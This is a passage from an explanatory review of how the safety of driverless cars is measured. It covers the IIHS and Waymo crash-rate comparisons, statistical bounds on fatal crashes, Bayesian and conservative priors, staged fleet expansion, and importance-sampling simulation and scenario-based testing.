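The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published a more independent comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the same federal crash reports as Waymo but a different method to make the human and automated records comparable. They read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

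The researchers began with 1,692 reports filed between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a car park's barrier arm hitting the car. Of the remaining 736, they judged 80 reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both to be cautious. An airbag deployment automatically made a crash reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and all three discussed any disagreements.

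Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles that way in the study period, and people drove about 222 billion non-freeway miles in the same urban areas.

| | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Per million miles, Waymo | Per million miles, human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
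| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95 percent interval for the overall reduction in crashes is 60 to 75 percent. Los Angeles accounts for 41 percent of the human miles but only 10 percent of Waymo's. Reweighting the human crash rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives 192 expected crashes and a 67 percent reduction, so the mix of cities hardly affects the result.

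Austin's result means very little, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are compatible with anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. The study does show a clear difference in how often cars ran into the back of another vehicle, which Waymo's did 91 percent less often than human drivers. Some of its other widely quoted figures are also weak. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 percent less often, but the interval for that figure includes zero. Their rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19 percent higher than the human one, but that figure is based on three crashes, and Waymo's later and larger data set has 86 percent fewer cyclist injury crashes than its benchmark.

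Teoh and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep doing this kind of analysis. Most of the crash descriptions they read contained redactions, and companies had blanked out some completely. The federal database doesn't mark the best report on each crash, and nobody has to report mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president warned that the present system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues also limit their conclusion to Waymo in the places they studied.

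### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it judges its mileage too small. A rough calculation shows how close it is.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of an automated car in the federal reports through the end of 2024. Journalists have since reported three fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that the first happened in January 2025, when a human driver in a Tesla caused a pile-up in San Francisco that killed a 27-year-old man. A motorcyclist died in Arizona the same year after riding into a Waymo. Both Waymos were empty and were hit from behind, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*.

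The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* reports that, according to police, an SUV struck a pedestrian, who fell into the opposite lane, where the Waymo hit him. But Waymo said that he struck the left rear of its car, which had already slowed to about 5 miles an hour. The calculation excludes this crash because it happened after the June cut-off and in a city that Waymo's mileage figures do not include.

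That leaves two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.74 per 100 million. For the 95 percent upper bound, the Poisson chance of two or fewer has to equal 5 percent. With *m* for the expected number of fatal crashes, that means

e^(−*m*) · (1 + *m* + *m*²/2) = 0.05,

so *m* = 6.30. Dividing by the mileage gives an upper bound of 2.32 per 100 million miles.

The IIHS data contain a better benchmark here than the national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes freeways and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved. Human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in those 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.21 times per 100 million miles.

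The bound is slightly above the benchmark, so the record does not quite show, at 95 percent confidence, that Waymo's cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. At the human rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes, and the chance of two or fewer would have been 6.3 percent. The record is also compatible with a rate one-seventeenth of the human one.

The benchmark is probably a little too high. It includes motorcycles, whose riders die far more often per mile than people in cars, and it covers 2021 to 2024, and American roads have become less deadly since then. If it were 8 percent lower, in line with the national fall between 2024 and 2025, the 6.3 percent would become about 8.7 percent. The benchmark also isn't adjusted for where in each city Waymo drives, which could shift it either way. The count of two is right only if journalists noticed every fatal crash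 since 2024. If they missed one, the upper bound would rise to 2.86.

Nobody has blamed Waymo's cars for any of the three deaths, so counting only at-fault vehicles would lower Waymo's count from two to zero and the upper bound to 1.10 per 100 million miles. But the benchmark would also have to leave out human drivers who were not at fault, and if that removed half the drivers it counts, the benchmark would be 1.10 as well.

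A firmer answer may come soon. If the Dallas crash is included and no others follow, Waymo would need about 352 million miles to bring the bound below the benchmark, and it added about 100 million in the first half of 2026. But anyone who repeats the test after each data release and stops at the first favourable result will wrongly declare success more than 5 percent of the time.

Until then, the 95 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes is a doubtful substitute for a measured reduction in deaths. If Waymo's fatal crashes had also fallen by 95 percent from the benchmark, the expected number in these miles would be 0.3, and the chance of two or more would be about 4 percent. These numbers are tiny, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths fall as much as injuries do.

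### Objections to the comparison

Waymo collects much of this evidence itself, and according to the Los Angeles Times, sceptics worry that companies have an incentive to under-report or misclassify incidents. NHTSA, for example, imposed a consent order on Cruise, the robotaxi firm that General Motors owned, for failing to report fully a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Waymo's defenders can answer that crash reports are compulsory, that the company publishes the case numbers so that others can repeat its analysis, and that IIHS classified the crashes itself. The mileage is harder to check because every study, including the IIHS one, relies on Waymo's own figures. But Waymo would have had to overstate its miles by a factor of three to account for the whole of the IIHS result.

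A second objection is that the cars keep to slow streets in mild weather. In the IIHS data, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes at lower speeds do less damage, whoever is driving. Both comparisons exclude freeways, and Waymo's weighting by place also compares its cars with people who drive in the same districts. But the weighting cannot separate quiet roads from busy ones within a district or adjust for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

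The weighting also makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS area includes Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most.

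A sceptic can therefore replace Waymo's benchmark with the IIHS injury rates for the four cities in that study, weighted by Waymo's latest mileage. With the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo still has about 68 percent fewer injury crashes. Without it, the reduction is about 53 percent, but that comparison is unfavourable to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never report. The estimated benefit depends heavily on the benchmark, but it is hard to find a reasonable benchmark that shows no benefit.

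Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the average human driver is too low a standard, and Teoh and colleagues agree that outperforming that driver does not make a car "safe". The average includes people who are drunk, texting or racing. Waymo replies that these people are part of the traffic its cars replace, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover.

The objection changes little for injuries. Even if bad driving of this kind caused half of the benchmark's injury crashes, and excluding it removed no miles, Waymo would have 183 injury crashes against an expected 512. The objection matters more for deaths. In 2024, 30 percent of deaths involved an alcohol-impaired driver. Reducing the fatal-crash benchmark by that share leaves an expected 4.2 fatal crashes for Waymo and raises the chance of two or fewer to 21 percent.

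Professional drivers would be another demanding comparison. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo's cars had about 14 crashes per million miles over roughly their first million driverless miles, close to the 15.5 for Uber drivers. That comparison is old and small, and it includes many minor collisions. Waymo says that no public data allow a better one based on injuries.

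Robotaxis also travel empty between fares, so fewer people are in them to be injured. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS crash sample had nobody inside, and Teoh and colleagues accept that this lowers the injury rate. But crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle occurred at a rate 82 percent below the benchmark, and empty cars cannot explain that difference, because a Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

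The last dispute is about fault. Waymo's supporters point out that other drivers cause most of its crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of their 64 cases. But a finding of legal fault can leave out what a robotaxi contributed. In Denver in August 2026, an empty Waymo stopped in a traffic lane. The van behind it stopped in time, but a third vehicle hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. Police cited the third vehicle's driver for following too closely. In CBS News' *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash*, both human drivers asked why the Waymo had stopped, and the van driver said he saw nobody crossing. Waymo said the car was yielding to a pedestrian.

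Waymo and IIHS count every crash regardless of fault, so they don't have to decide who was to blame. But Waymo's method leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car. It would have excluded the van's crash if the van had stopped a few inches short of the Waymo.

### Tesla and the missing mileage

Tesla runs robotaxis in Austin and launched its purpose-built Cybercab there in September 2026. Like other operators, it has to report crashes to NHTSA. But according to IIHS, Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

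Suppose Tesla's reports listed ten crashes in Austin. If its cars had driven a million miles without a human driver, and all ten crashes were serious enough for a police report, the rate would be 10 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate of 3.48 that IIHS calculated for the city. But IIHS judged only 22 percent of reported crashes to be that serious. If two of the ten were, the rate would be 2 per million miles, well below the human rate. If the cars had also driven five million miles instead of one million, it would be 0.4. Determining the actual rate requires the mileage and descriptions detailed enough to show which crashes were serious enough to count.

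A fair benchmark would also have to match Tesla's hours. Its Austin service stopped at 10 p.m. until October 2026 and now stops at 11. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so a comparison with drivers at all hours would favor Tesla. The reports would also have to show whether a person was supervising the car, either from inside it or remotely. Miles that Tesla owners drive with the company's driver-assistance software cannot replace the missing data, because the owner is still responsible for the driving.

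Waymo's record does not show how safe Tesla's cars are, because the two companies use different software and different sensors, and Tesla's cars have no lidar. Results can differ widely even between companies in the same city. In the 2024 comparison from San Francisco, Cruise's driverless cars crashed about four times as often per mile as Waymo's.

Researchers can still learn something from crash reports alone. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across every company that files them with the mix among human drivers. An unusually large share of collisions at junctions, for example, might point to a weakness there. But a company's cars could have the same mix of crashes as human drivers and still crash ten times as often.

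## The case for combining road miles with prior knowledge

Counting miles alone ignores what people already knew about a self-driving car before the test. A company that sends a driverless car onto public roads has already run it in simulation and on test tracks, and somebody has judged it safe enough to start. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues argue that assessors should put this judgement into numbers and combine it with the road record. A feasible number of miles can then support a useful claim if the assessor can defend the judgement.

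### Updating a failure rate

A Bayesian assessor needs a prior, and a common choice for a failure rate is the gamma distribution, because it makes the updating simple. A gamma prior has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and behaves like the record of an imaginary earlier test with *a* failures in *b* miles. After a real test with *k* failures in *n* miles, the assessor adds the two records together, and the expected failure rate becomes

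(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *n*).

Suppose two engineers both expect a new car to cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The first is fairly sure of this, and her prior counts as much as having observed 4 deaths in 367 million miles. The second thinks the car is probably much safer than the human rate but could be much worse, and his prior counts as much as a quarter of a death in 23 million miles. The car then drives 275 million miles without causing a death.

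| | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per 100 million miles, before the test | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Expected deaths per 100 million miles, after the test | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Probability after the test that the car is at least as safe as human drivers | 92% | 99.6% |

If a regulator asks for 95 percent, the car fails on the first engineer's prior and passes easily on the second's. Their estimates would converge only after a few dozen deaths, which is too late to be useful. Zhao and colleagues object that people often pick such curves for mathematical convenience. The curve then contains assumptions that nobody has defended, and these can decide the result when the record has few or no failures.

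### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) does not require the assessor to specify a full prior distribution. The assessor states only the few beliefs about the failure rate that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that is least favourable to the safety claim. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out an early version for a single expert's claim. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues adapted CBI to cars and extended it to tests in which failures occur.

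In their version the assessor supplies three numbers:

- ε, the failure rate per mile that the engineers were aiming for;
- θ, the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car's rate is no higher than ε;
- *p*ₗ, a floor below which the rate cannot be, because even a car with perfect software can lose a tyre on a highway.

The claim under test is that the failure rate is no higher than some limit *p*, which is less strict than ε. Let *L*(*x*) = *x*^*k* · (1 − *x*)^(*n* − *k*), the probability of a particular record with *k* failures in *n* miles if the true rate is *x*. According to the main theorem, the least favourable prior has only two possible failure rates. One is an acceptable rate *x*₁, with probability θ, and the other is an unacceptable rate *x*₃, with probability 1 − θ. The lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs is then

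θ · *L*(*x*₁) / [θ · *L*(*x*₁) + (1 − θ) · *L*(*x*₃)].

For a record without failures, *x*₁ is ε and *x*₃ is just above *p*. A car that barely meets the goal is less likely to produce a clean record than any other car that meets it, while a car that is barely too dangerous is more likely to produce one than any other car that is too dangerous. The prior puts no probability between ε and *p*, because any probability there would support the claim.

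In the papers' driving example, engineers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. The assessor is 90 percent confident that they have succeeded, and wants to claim with 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, so *p* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. This takes 69 million miles without a death. A car that just meets the goal has a 99 percent chance of driving that far without killing anyone, and a car slightly worse than human drivers has a 47 percent chance. The confidence is therefore

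0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 0.95.

Kalra and Paddock's classical calculation requires 275 million miles, four times as many. To see where the saving comes from, the theorem can be solved for the mileage. For a confidence *c* and no failures,

*n* ≈ ln[ *c*/(1 − *c*) · (1 − θ)/θ ] / (*p* − ε).

| Confidence before the test that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
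|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who gives the car even odds of meeting the goal needs about as many miles as the classical calculation requires, and a more doubtful assessor needs more. One who starts out 95 percent sure needs no test. In the driving example, 69 million miles raise the assessor's confidence only from 90 to 95 percent, so most of the final confidence comes from prior belief. Unlike the classical 95 percent, though, this figure is the probability that the car is safe enough, given the assessor's beliefs.

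No clean record, however long, can support a claim stricter than the goal, ε, because the stated beliefs don't cover rates below it. Claims only slightly weaker than ε take more miles than they would with the classical method. Combining road miles with prior knowledge is most practical for modest targets. If the goal for a farm vehicle is one failure in 10,000 miles, an assessor who is 90 percent confident that the vehicle meets it can claim a rate below one in 1,000 after about 830 clean miles, compared with about 3,000 by the classical method.

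The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that the prior giving the least confidence that the failure rate is below a limit is not the one giving the highest expected failure rate. An assessor who reuses the worst-case prior from one question for the other will get an answer that is too optimistic.

### When the test includes a death

A single death during the test reverses the comparison, so that the theorem requires more miles than the classical method. For a car that meets the goal, the least favourable rate is now the lowest possible one, because a car that almost never kills anyone would be very unlikely to produce a death during the test. So *x*₁ moves from ε down to the floor, which the papers set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. With the same 90 percent prior confidence, the theorem requires about 1.56 billion miles to show that the car is at least as safe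 as human drivers, compared with 435 million for the classical method with one death.

The floor makes no difference to the result for a clean record, but it matters a great deal for Waymo, whose cars have been in two fatal crashes. A classical test would need 285 million miles, against the 271.3 million on record, to put Waymo's cars below the human benchmark of 2.21 fatal crashes per 100 million. An assessor who had been 90 percent confident that the cars were 100 times better than the benchmark, and who used the same floor of 10⁻¹⁵, would need about 1.6 billion. That floor is far too low for a count that includes crashes other drivers cause, because other drivers will sometimes hit even a perfect car. With a floor of one fatal crash in ten billion miles, the requirement drops to about 525 million. An assessor therefore has to defend the floor as carefully as the prior confidence.

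Salako and Muhammad (2026) report in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the level of detail in the record can matter even more. They consider a safety monitor that checks each manoeuvre the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real hazard. Before any error occurs, all their conservative assessors need the same number of correct decisions to reach 95 percent confidence, whether or not the log distinguishes the two kinds of error.

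Suppose the monitor then raises one false alarm, and the assessor has stated a floor only for the total error rate. Those beliefs allow a prior in which every good monitor occasionally misses hazards but never raises a false alarm. The false alarm then proves that this monitor is not a good one, so the assessor's confidence falls to zero, and no number of later correct decisions can restore it. If the log had recorded only "one error", a finite number of correct decisions would have restored it. The assessor who knows less about the error therefore ends up more confident, which is why Salako and Muhammad warn that coarse data can be dangerously misleading even in a conservative calculation.

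Their remedy is to state a separate floor for each kind of error, which makes recovery possible again. This requires evidence of how often comparable monitors make each kind, and a company can collect that evidence only if it logs each kind separately.

### Clean miles that lower confidence

All of these results assume that a failure in one mile has no bearing on the next. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that assumption. At first, the ordinary calculation and the conservative one give nearly the same confidence. As failure-free miles accumulate, the ordinary figure approaches certainty and can become the most optimistic figure consistent with the assessor's beliefs. The conservative figure can eventually fall, even without a failure.

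A good car whose failures are independent should still fail occasionally, so an extremely long clean run is unlikely even for that car. A worse car whose failures come in clusters could easily go just as long between clusters. Past a certain point, further clean miles fit the worse car better. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, for a simple reactor protection system, this effect disappears if the system might have no dangerous faults. Learned driving software is much too complex for that to be a safe assumption.

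When a single total mixes different driving conditions, easy miles can also make up for a shortage of difficult ones. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a separate Bayesian estimate for each kind of driving situation, updated as evidence arrives. Separate estimates prevent this problem, but each has less data. If 2 percent of a fleet's 100 million miles are on wet roads, the estimate for wet roads is based on only two million miles.

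### Confidence in stages

In a 2025 talk, Strigini (2025) showed how much a small doubt can matter before a system has any record. Suppose engineers claim to have proved that the probability of a mishap per mission is 10⁻⁷, and an assessor is 90 percent confident in the proof. If the proof is wrong, the probability could be as high as 10⁻². The assessor should then expect a probability of about

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

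which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. A backup argument that the probability is at most 10⁻⁴ even if the proof is wrong would bring the result down to about 10⁻⁵. Safe operation also lowers it, because a system that fails once in a hundred missions will soon have a mishap.

This suggests starting small and expanding as the record grows, as robotaxi companies already do. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast the expansion can go. It considers how likely the fleet is to get through its next stage without a mishap, rather than trying to bound the failure rate over the fleet's whole life.

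In the simplest version, the assessor has prior confidence *P* that the system has no dangerous faults. If it does have them, let *y* be the chance that it would have survived the operation so far. Its chance of also surviving a future period *k* times as long is *y*^(*k* + 1). After a clean record, the probability of no mishap in that future period is therefore at least the smallest value of

[*P* + (1 − *P*) · *y*^(*k* + 1)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*) · *y*]

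for any *y* between 0 and 1. The table gives the prior confidence that keeps this minimum at 95 percent.

| Length of the next period, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

In the 1993 calculation, which assumed no prior knowledge, a system had only an even chance of repeating its clean record. In this calculation, an assessor with 82 percent prior confidence can be 95 percent confident that it will. An assessor with almost no prior confidence can still justify a short extension of that record, but a very long extension requires nearly 95 percent prior confidence.

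Bishop and colleagues apply this to a small test fleet whose cars each drive 10,000 kilometres a month. An assessor is 80 percent confident that the accident rate is no higher than one per 100 million kilometres, which is close to the human rate for fatal crashes. At that rate, the chance of an accident in the first 100 vehicle-months is low enough to treat as zero. The assessor requires a 90 percent chance of no accident, so each new period can be up to three times as long as all past operation. The company runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. After those 13 vehicle-months, the fleet can run for another 39, or 4.3 months with nine cars.

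Those 13 vehicle-months cover only 130,000 kilometres. A car that averaged one accident per million kilometres, 100 times the rate the assessor had in mind, would have an 88 percent chance of driving 130,000 kilometres without one. So the clean record is weak evidence that the car is as safe as a human driver. It supports only the narrower claim that the next stage will probably be free of mishaps.

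A growing fleet sooner reaches the mileage that its clean record supports. If the fleet stays the same size and *k* is 5, one clean year supports the next five. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, and one clean year supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years. Five clean years of steady production would support another 7.2 years, but only 5.8 if production then doubled.

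One mishap reduces the calculated confidence to zero, because it proves that the system is not free of dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a serious accident would be an alarming sign. But even an acceptable car will have one eventually. A car that just meets a target of one mishap per 100 million kilometres has a 50 percent chance of a mishap within about 70 million. They therefore recommend the method for the early testing of public-road cars, and for the whole life of simpler machines such as driverless trucks in a mine. The method also requires that the vehicle and its surroundings not become more dangerous.

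### Where a strong prior could come from

Both methods depend on the confidence the assessor had before the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the fraction of similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults. No such record exists for the driving example. Showing directly that one earlier system had a death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile would take about 27 billion miles without a death, roughly 100 times Waymo's total.

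A simple safety monitor without machine learning is a more promising source of confidence. It might reliably stop a mining truck in front of a fixed obstacle. City traffic is harder because the dangers are more varied, and a car that brakes for every possible hazard is of little use as a taxi. Bishop and colleagues add that nobody can rate a monitor separately from the car it protects, because how well it works depends on which mistakes the driving software makes.

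Another possible source of prior knowledge is the trend in disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months, and estimated that the next would come after 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such forecasts help a company plan its tests, but they are poor evidence of safety. Safety drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss real danger, and the trend may not hold after the latest software update.

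That leaves expert judgement, for which Salako and Muhammad recommend formal interviews. Experts review the test results and development records, then say how surprised they would be by particular failures. Assessors of nuclear risk have used such methods. Others can inspect a judgement reached this way, but it may still be wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that even thorough assessments made before operation can be badly wrong. If experts could defend any confidence level from 50 to 90 percent in the driving example, the required mileage could range from 273 million miles at 50 percent to 69 million at 90 percent.

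In 2019, Zhao and colleagues called the problem of justifying a strong enough prior for self-driving cars "unsolved", and the interviews do not solve it. But the prior can be much weaker than the one in their example. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is twice as safe as human drivers, rather than 100 times as safe, the theorem requires 137 million miles without a death, which is half the classical figure. A fleet's injury record might justify that belief long before the fleet has driven enough to measure its death rate, although the assessor would need separate evidence that injury and death rates fall together.

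## The case for simulation and accelerated testing

Road testing produces evidence slowly because almost all miles are uneventful. An hour behind a lorry on a clear street adds to a car's mileage but reveals little about what the car would do if the lorry shed its load. Supporters of accelerated testing propose exposing the driving system to dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road, usually in a simulator, and then adjusting the result to reflect how often they really occur. The adjustment is mathematically sound, but the adjusted figure is only as good as the simulator's model of real traffic.

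### The cost of waiting for crashes

A simulated mile is cheap, but simulating ordinary traffic does not solve the problem. As with road miles, the precision of an estimated crash rate depends only on the number of crashes. If each trial, which might be a mile or a trip, ends in a crash with probability *p*, then *n* trials produce about *np* crashes, and the relative standard error is about 1/√(*np*). Setting this to 10 percent gives

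*n* ≈ 100/*p*.

Estimating a death rate near that of human drivers takes about 9 billion miles, whether real or simulated. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) puts Waymo's total simulated driving at 15 billion miles. That total would have been enough for only one such estimate, and the software changed many times over those miles.

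### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the standard way to estimate the probability of a rare event with fewer trials. The tester makes dangerous situations more common, then gives each crash a weight that corrects for how much more common those situations have become.

Let *x* be one possible course of events in a trial and *Op*(*x*) its probability in ordinary traffic. As before, *I*(*x*) is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it does not. Let *q*(*x*) be the probability that the tester gives *x* instead. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) changes nothing, so

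*p* = Σ *I*(*x*) · *Op*(*x*) = Σ *I*(*x*) · [*Op*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] · *q*(*x*).

The last expression is an average over situations drawn from *q*. The tester can therefore draw *x*₁ to *x*ₙ from *q* and estimate *p* as

(1/*n*) · Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) · *w*(*x*ᵢ), where *w*(*x*) = *Op*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

This estimate is unbiased (right on average over many repetitions of the test) if *q* gives a nonzero probability to every situation in which a crash could happen.

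For example, suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one encounter in 10,000, and the tested car hits it in 1 percent of those cases and never otherwise. The crash probability is one in a million, so plain sampling needs about 100 million encounters to estimate it with a relative standard error of about 10 percent. If the simulator makes the car ahead brake violently half the time, each of those encounters has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 100 of 20,000 simulated encounters will end in a crash, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. The relative standard error is still about 10 percent, with one five-thousandth as many encounters.

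An unbiased method can still give a wrong estimate in nearly every test. Suppose the car also has an unsuspected fault that causes a crash in one ordinary encounter in a million, which raises the true crash probability to two in a million. The 20,000 trials include only 10,000 ordinary encounters, so 99 percent of such tests will miss the fault and produce an estimate of about one in a million, with a misleadingly small standard error. In the other 1 percent, a single crash with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to roughly 100 in a million, which brings the average across all tests to the correct figure. Importance sampling saves trials only when the tester already knows roughly which situations cause crashes.

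### Traffic that challenges the car

On a real road, dozens of vehicles interact for minutes at a time. If the tester altered all their behaviour at every moment, the weights would multiply and the variance of the estimate would grow exponentially. Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan avoid this by altering one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments.

One simulator from 2021 is based on recordings of human driving, limited to highways in daylight and on dry roads. For each arrangement of nearby vehicles, its developers counted how often drivers braked, accelerated or changed lane. Once a second, each background vehicle in the simulator chooses a manoeuvre at random, using those frequencies as probabilities. To find the critical moments, the simulator scores every manoeuvre open to every nearby vehicle by multiplying its frequency in ordinary driving by the probability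 that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. Because the tested software is a black box, the simulator uses simpler driving models in its place to calculate the probability of a crash.

The vehicle with the highest total score becomes the challenger. It sometimes follows its ordinary behaviour and otherwise picks a manoeuvre with probability proportional to its score. For each manoeuvre the challenger makes, the simulator divides the ordinary probability by the altered one, then multiplies these ratios together to get the weight of the run. Fewer than 2 percent of the surrounding vehicles' manoeuvres had to change.

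In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to set the probability that the challenger would make a dangerous move at each moment. They rewarded the network for making the estimate of the crash rate more precise, rather than for causing more crashes. An ordinary learning algorithm made no progress because dangerous moments are so rare, so the researchers removed the uneventful time steps, more than 99 percent of the total, and trained the network on the rest.

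They also tested a real Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track and an urban track. The surrounding traffic was virtual, and a computer synchronized it with the car's movements. The table shows how many runs each method needed for a 90 percent confidence interval extending 30 percent on either side of the estimate.

| Test | Runs in ordinary traffic | Runs with challengers | Speed-up |
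|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: simulated highway, rule-based car | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021: simulated highway, car trained by trial and error | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
| 2023: simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023: simulated three-lane highway, 25 kilometres | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| 2023: simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
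| 2023: real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023: real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

To check the method, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic and 3.15 million with challengers. Before weighting, the crash rate was 3.21 per thousand runs with challengers, about 20,000 times the rate of 1.58 per ten million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the test, both overall and for each type of crash. The ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes, so the test could have missed a discrepancy of up to a third. The check was still worth making, because an alternative way of training the network, which the researchers rejected, produced an environment that underestimated the crash rate.

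Nobody can check the track results in the same way, since a real car cannot make 25 million runs. The highway estimate, a crash probability of about one in a million, comes from 156 runs, so it depends almost entirely on the weights. Even a perfect match with ordinary simulated traffic would show only that the arithmetic is correct, not that the simulated traffic resembles traffic on a real road.

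### Finding failures and counting them

Engineers who want to repair a system may care more about how it fails than how often. In adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to self-driving cars in 2018, a learning program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as a pedestrian's pace or the noise in a sensor. The program receives a reward when the car fails and a penalty for improbable disturbances. Over many attempts, it learns to produce failures that could plausibly happen.

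Feng and colleagues ran a cruder search of this kind. Their program controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and earned 20 points for each crash, with no penalty for improbability. In one result, three vehicles boxed the car in from different sides until it crashed. An engineer can learn from such a case, but the number of crashes found depends on how long and how well the program searched. It might find fifty failures that are all far too rare to matter, or find none because the search was poor.

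Fixing the faults the search finds doesn't necessarily make the car much safer either. In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues point out that if a test uncovers only faults that would each show up once in 5,000 years, fixing all of them may do less good than fixing one that would show up every five years.

### Scenario-based testing

Most developers and regulators organise their tests around scenarios. A tester might start with a sentence such as "a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars" and turn it into a machine-readable description. The tester then sets a range for each variable, perhaps 20 to 40 miles an hour for the car and 1 to 2 metres per second for the pedestrian, which makes it a "logical" scenario. Fixing every value, for example at 31 miles an hour and 1.4 metres per second at dusk, gives a "concrete" scenario that a simulator or a test track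 can run.

The attraction is that testers can visit every kind of danger they can think of without waiting for it. Zhao and colleagues accept this but argue that the practice lacks a statistical foundation. There is no agreed rule for when to stop. Testers often aim to cover a given share of the possible scenarios, but the share depends on how finely they divide speeds and distances, and complete coverage still does not yield a failure rate. If θᵢ is the chance of failure in logical scenario *i* and *Op*ᵢ is how often that scenario comes up on the road, the overall probability of failure per scenario is

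θ = Σ θᵢ · *Op*ᵢ.

A test report that lists passes and failures for each scenario gives information only about θᵢ. Without knowing how often each scenario occurs on the road, nobody can tell whether a 1 percent failure rate in one of them poses a serious risk or a negligible one.

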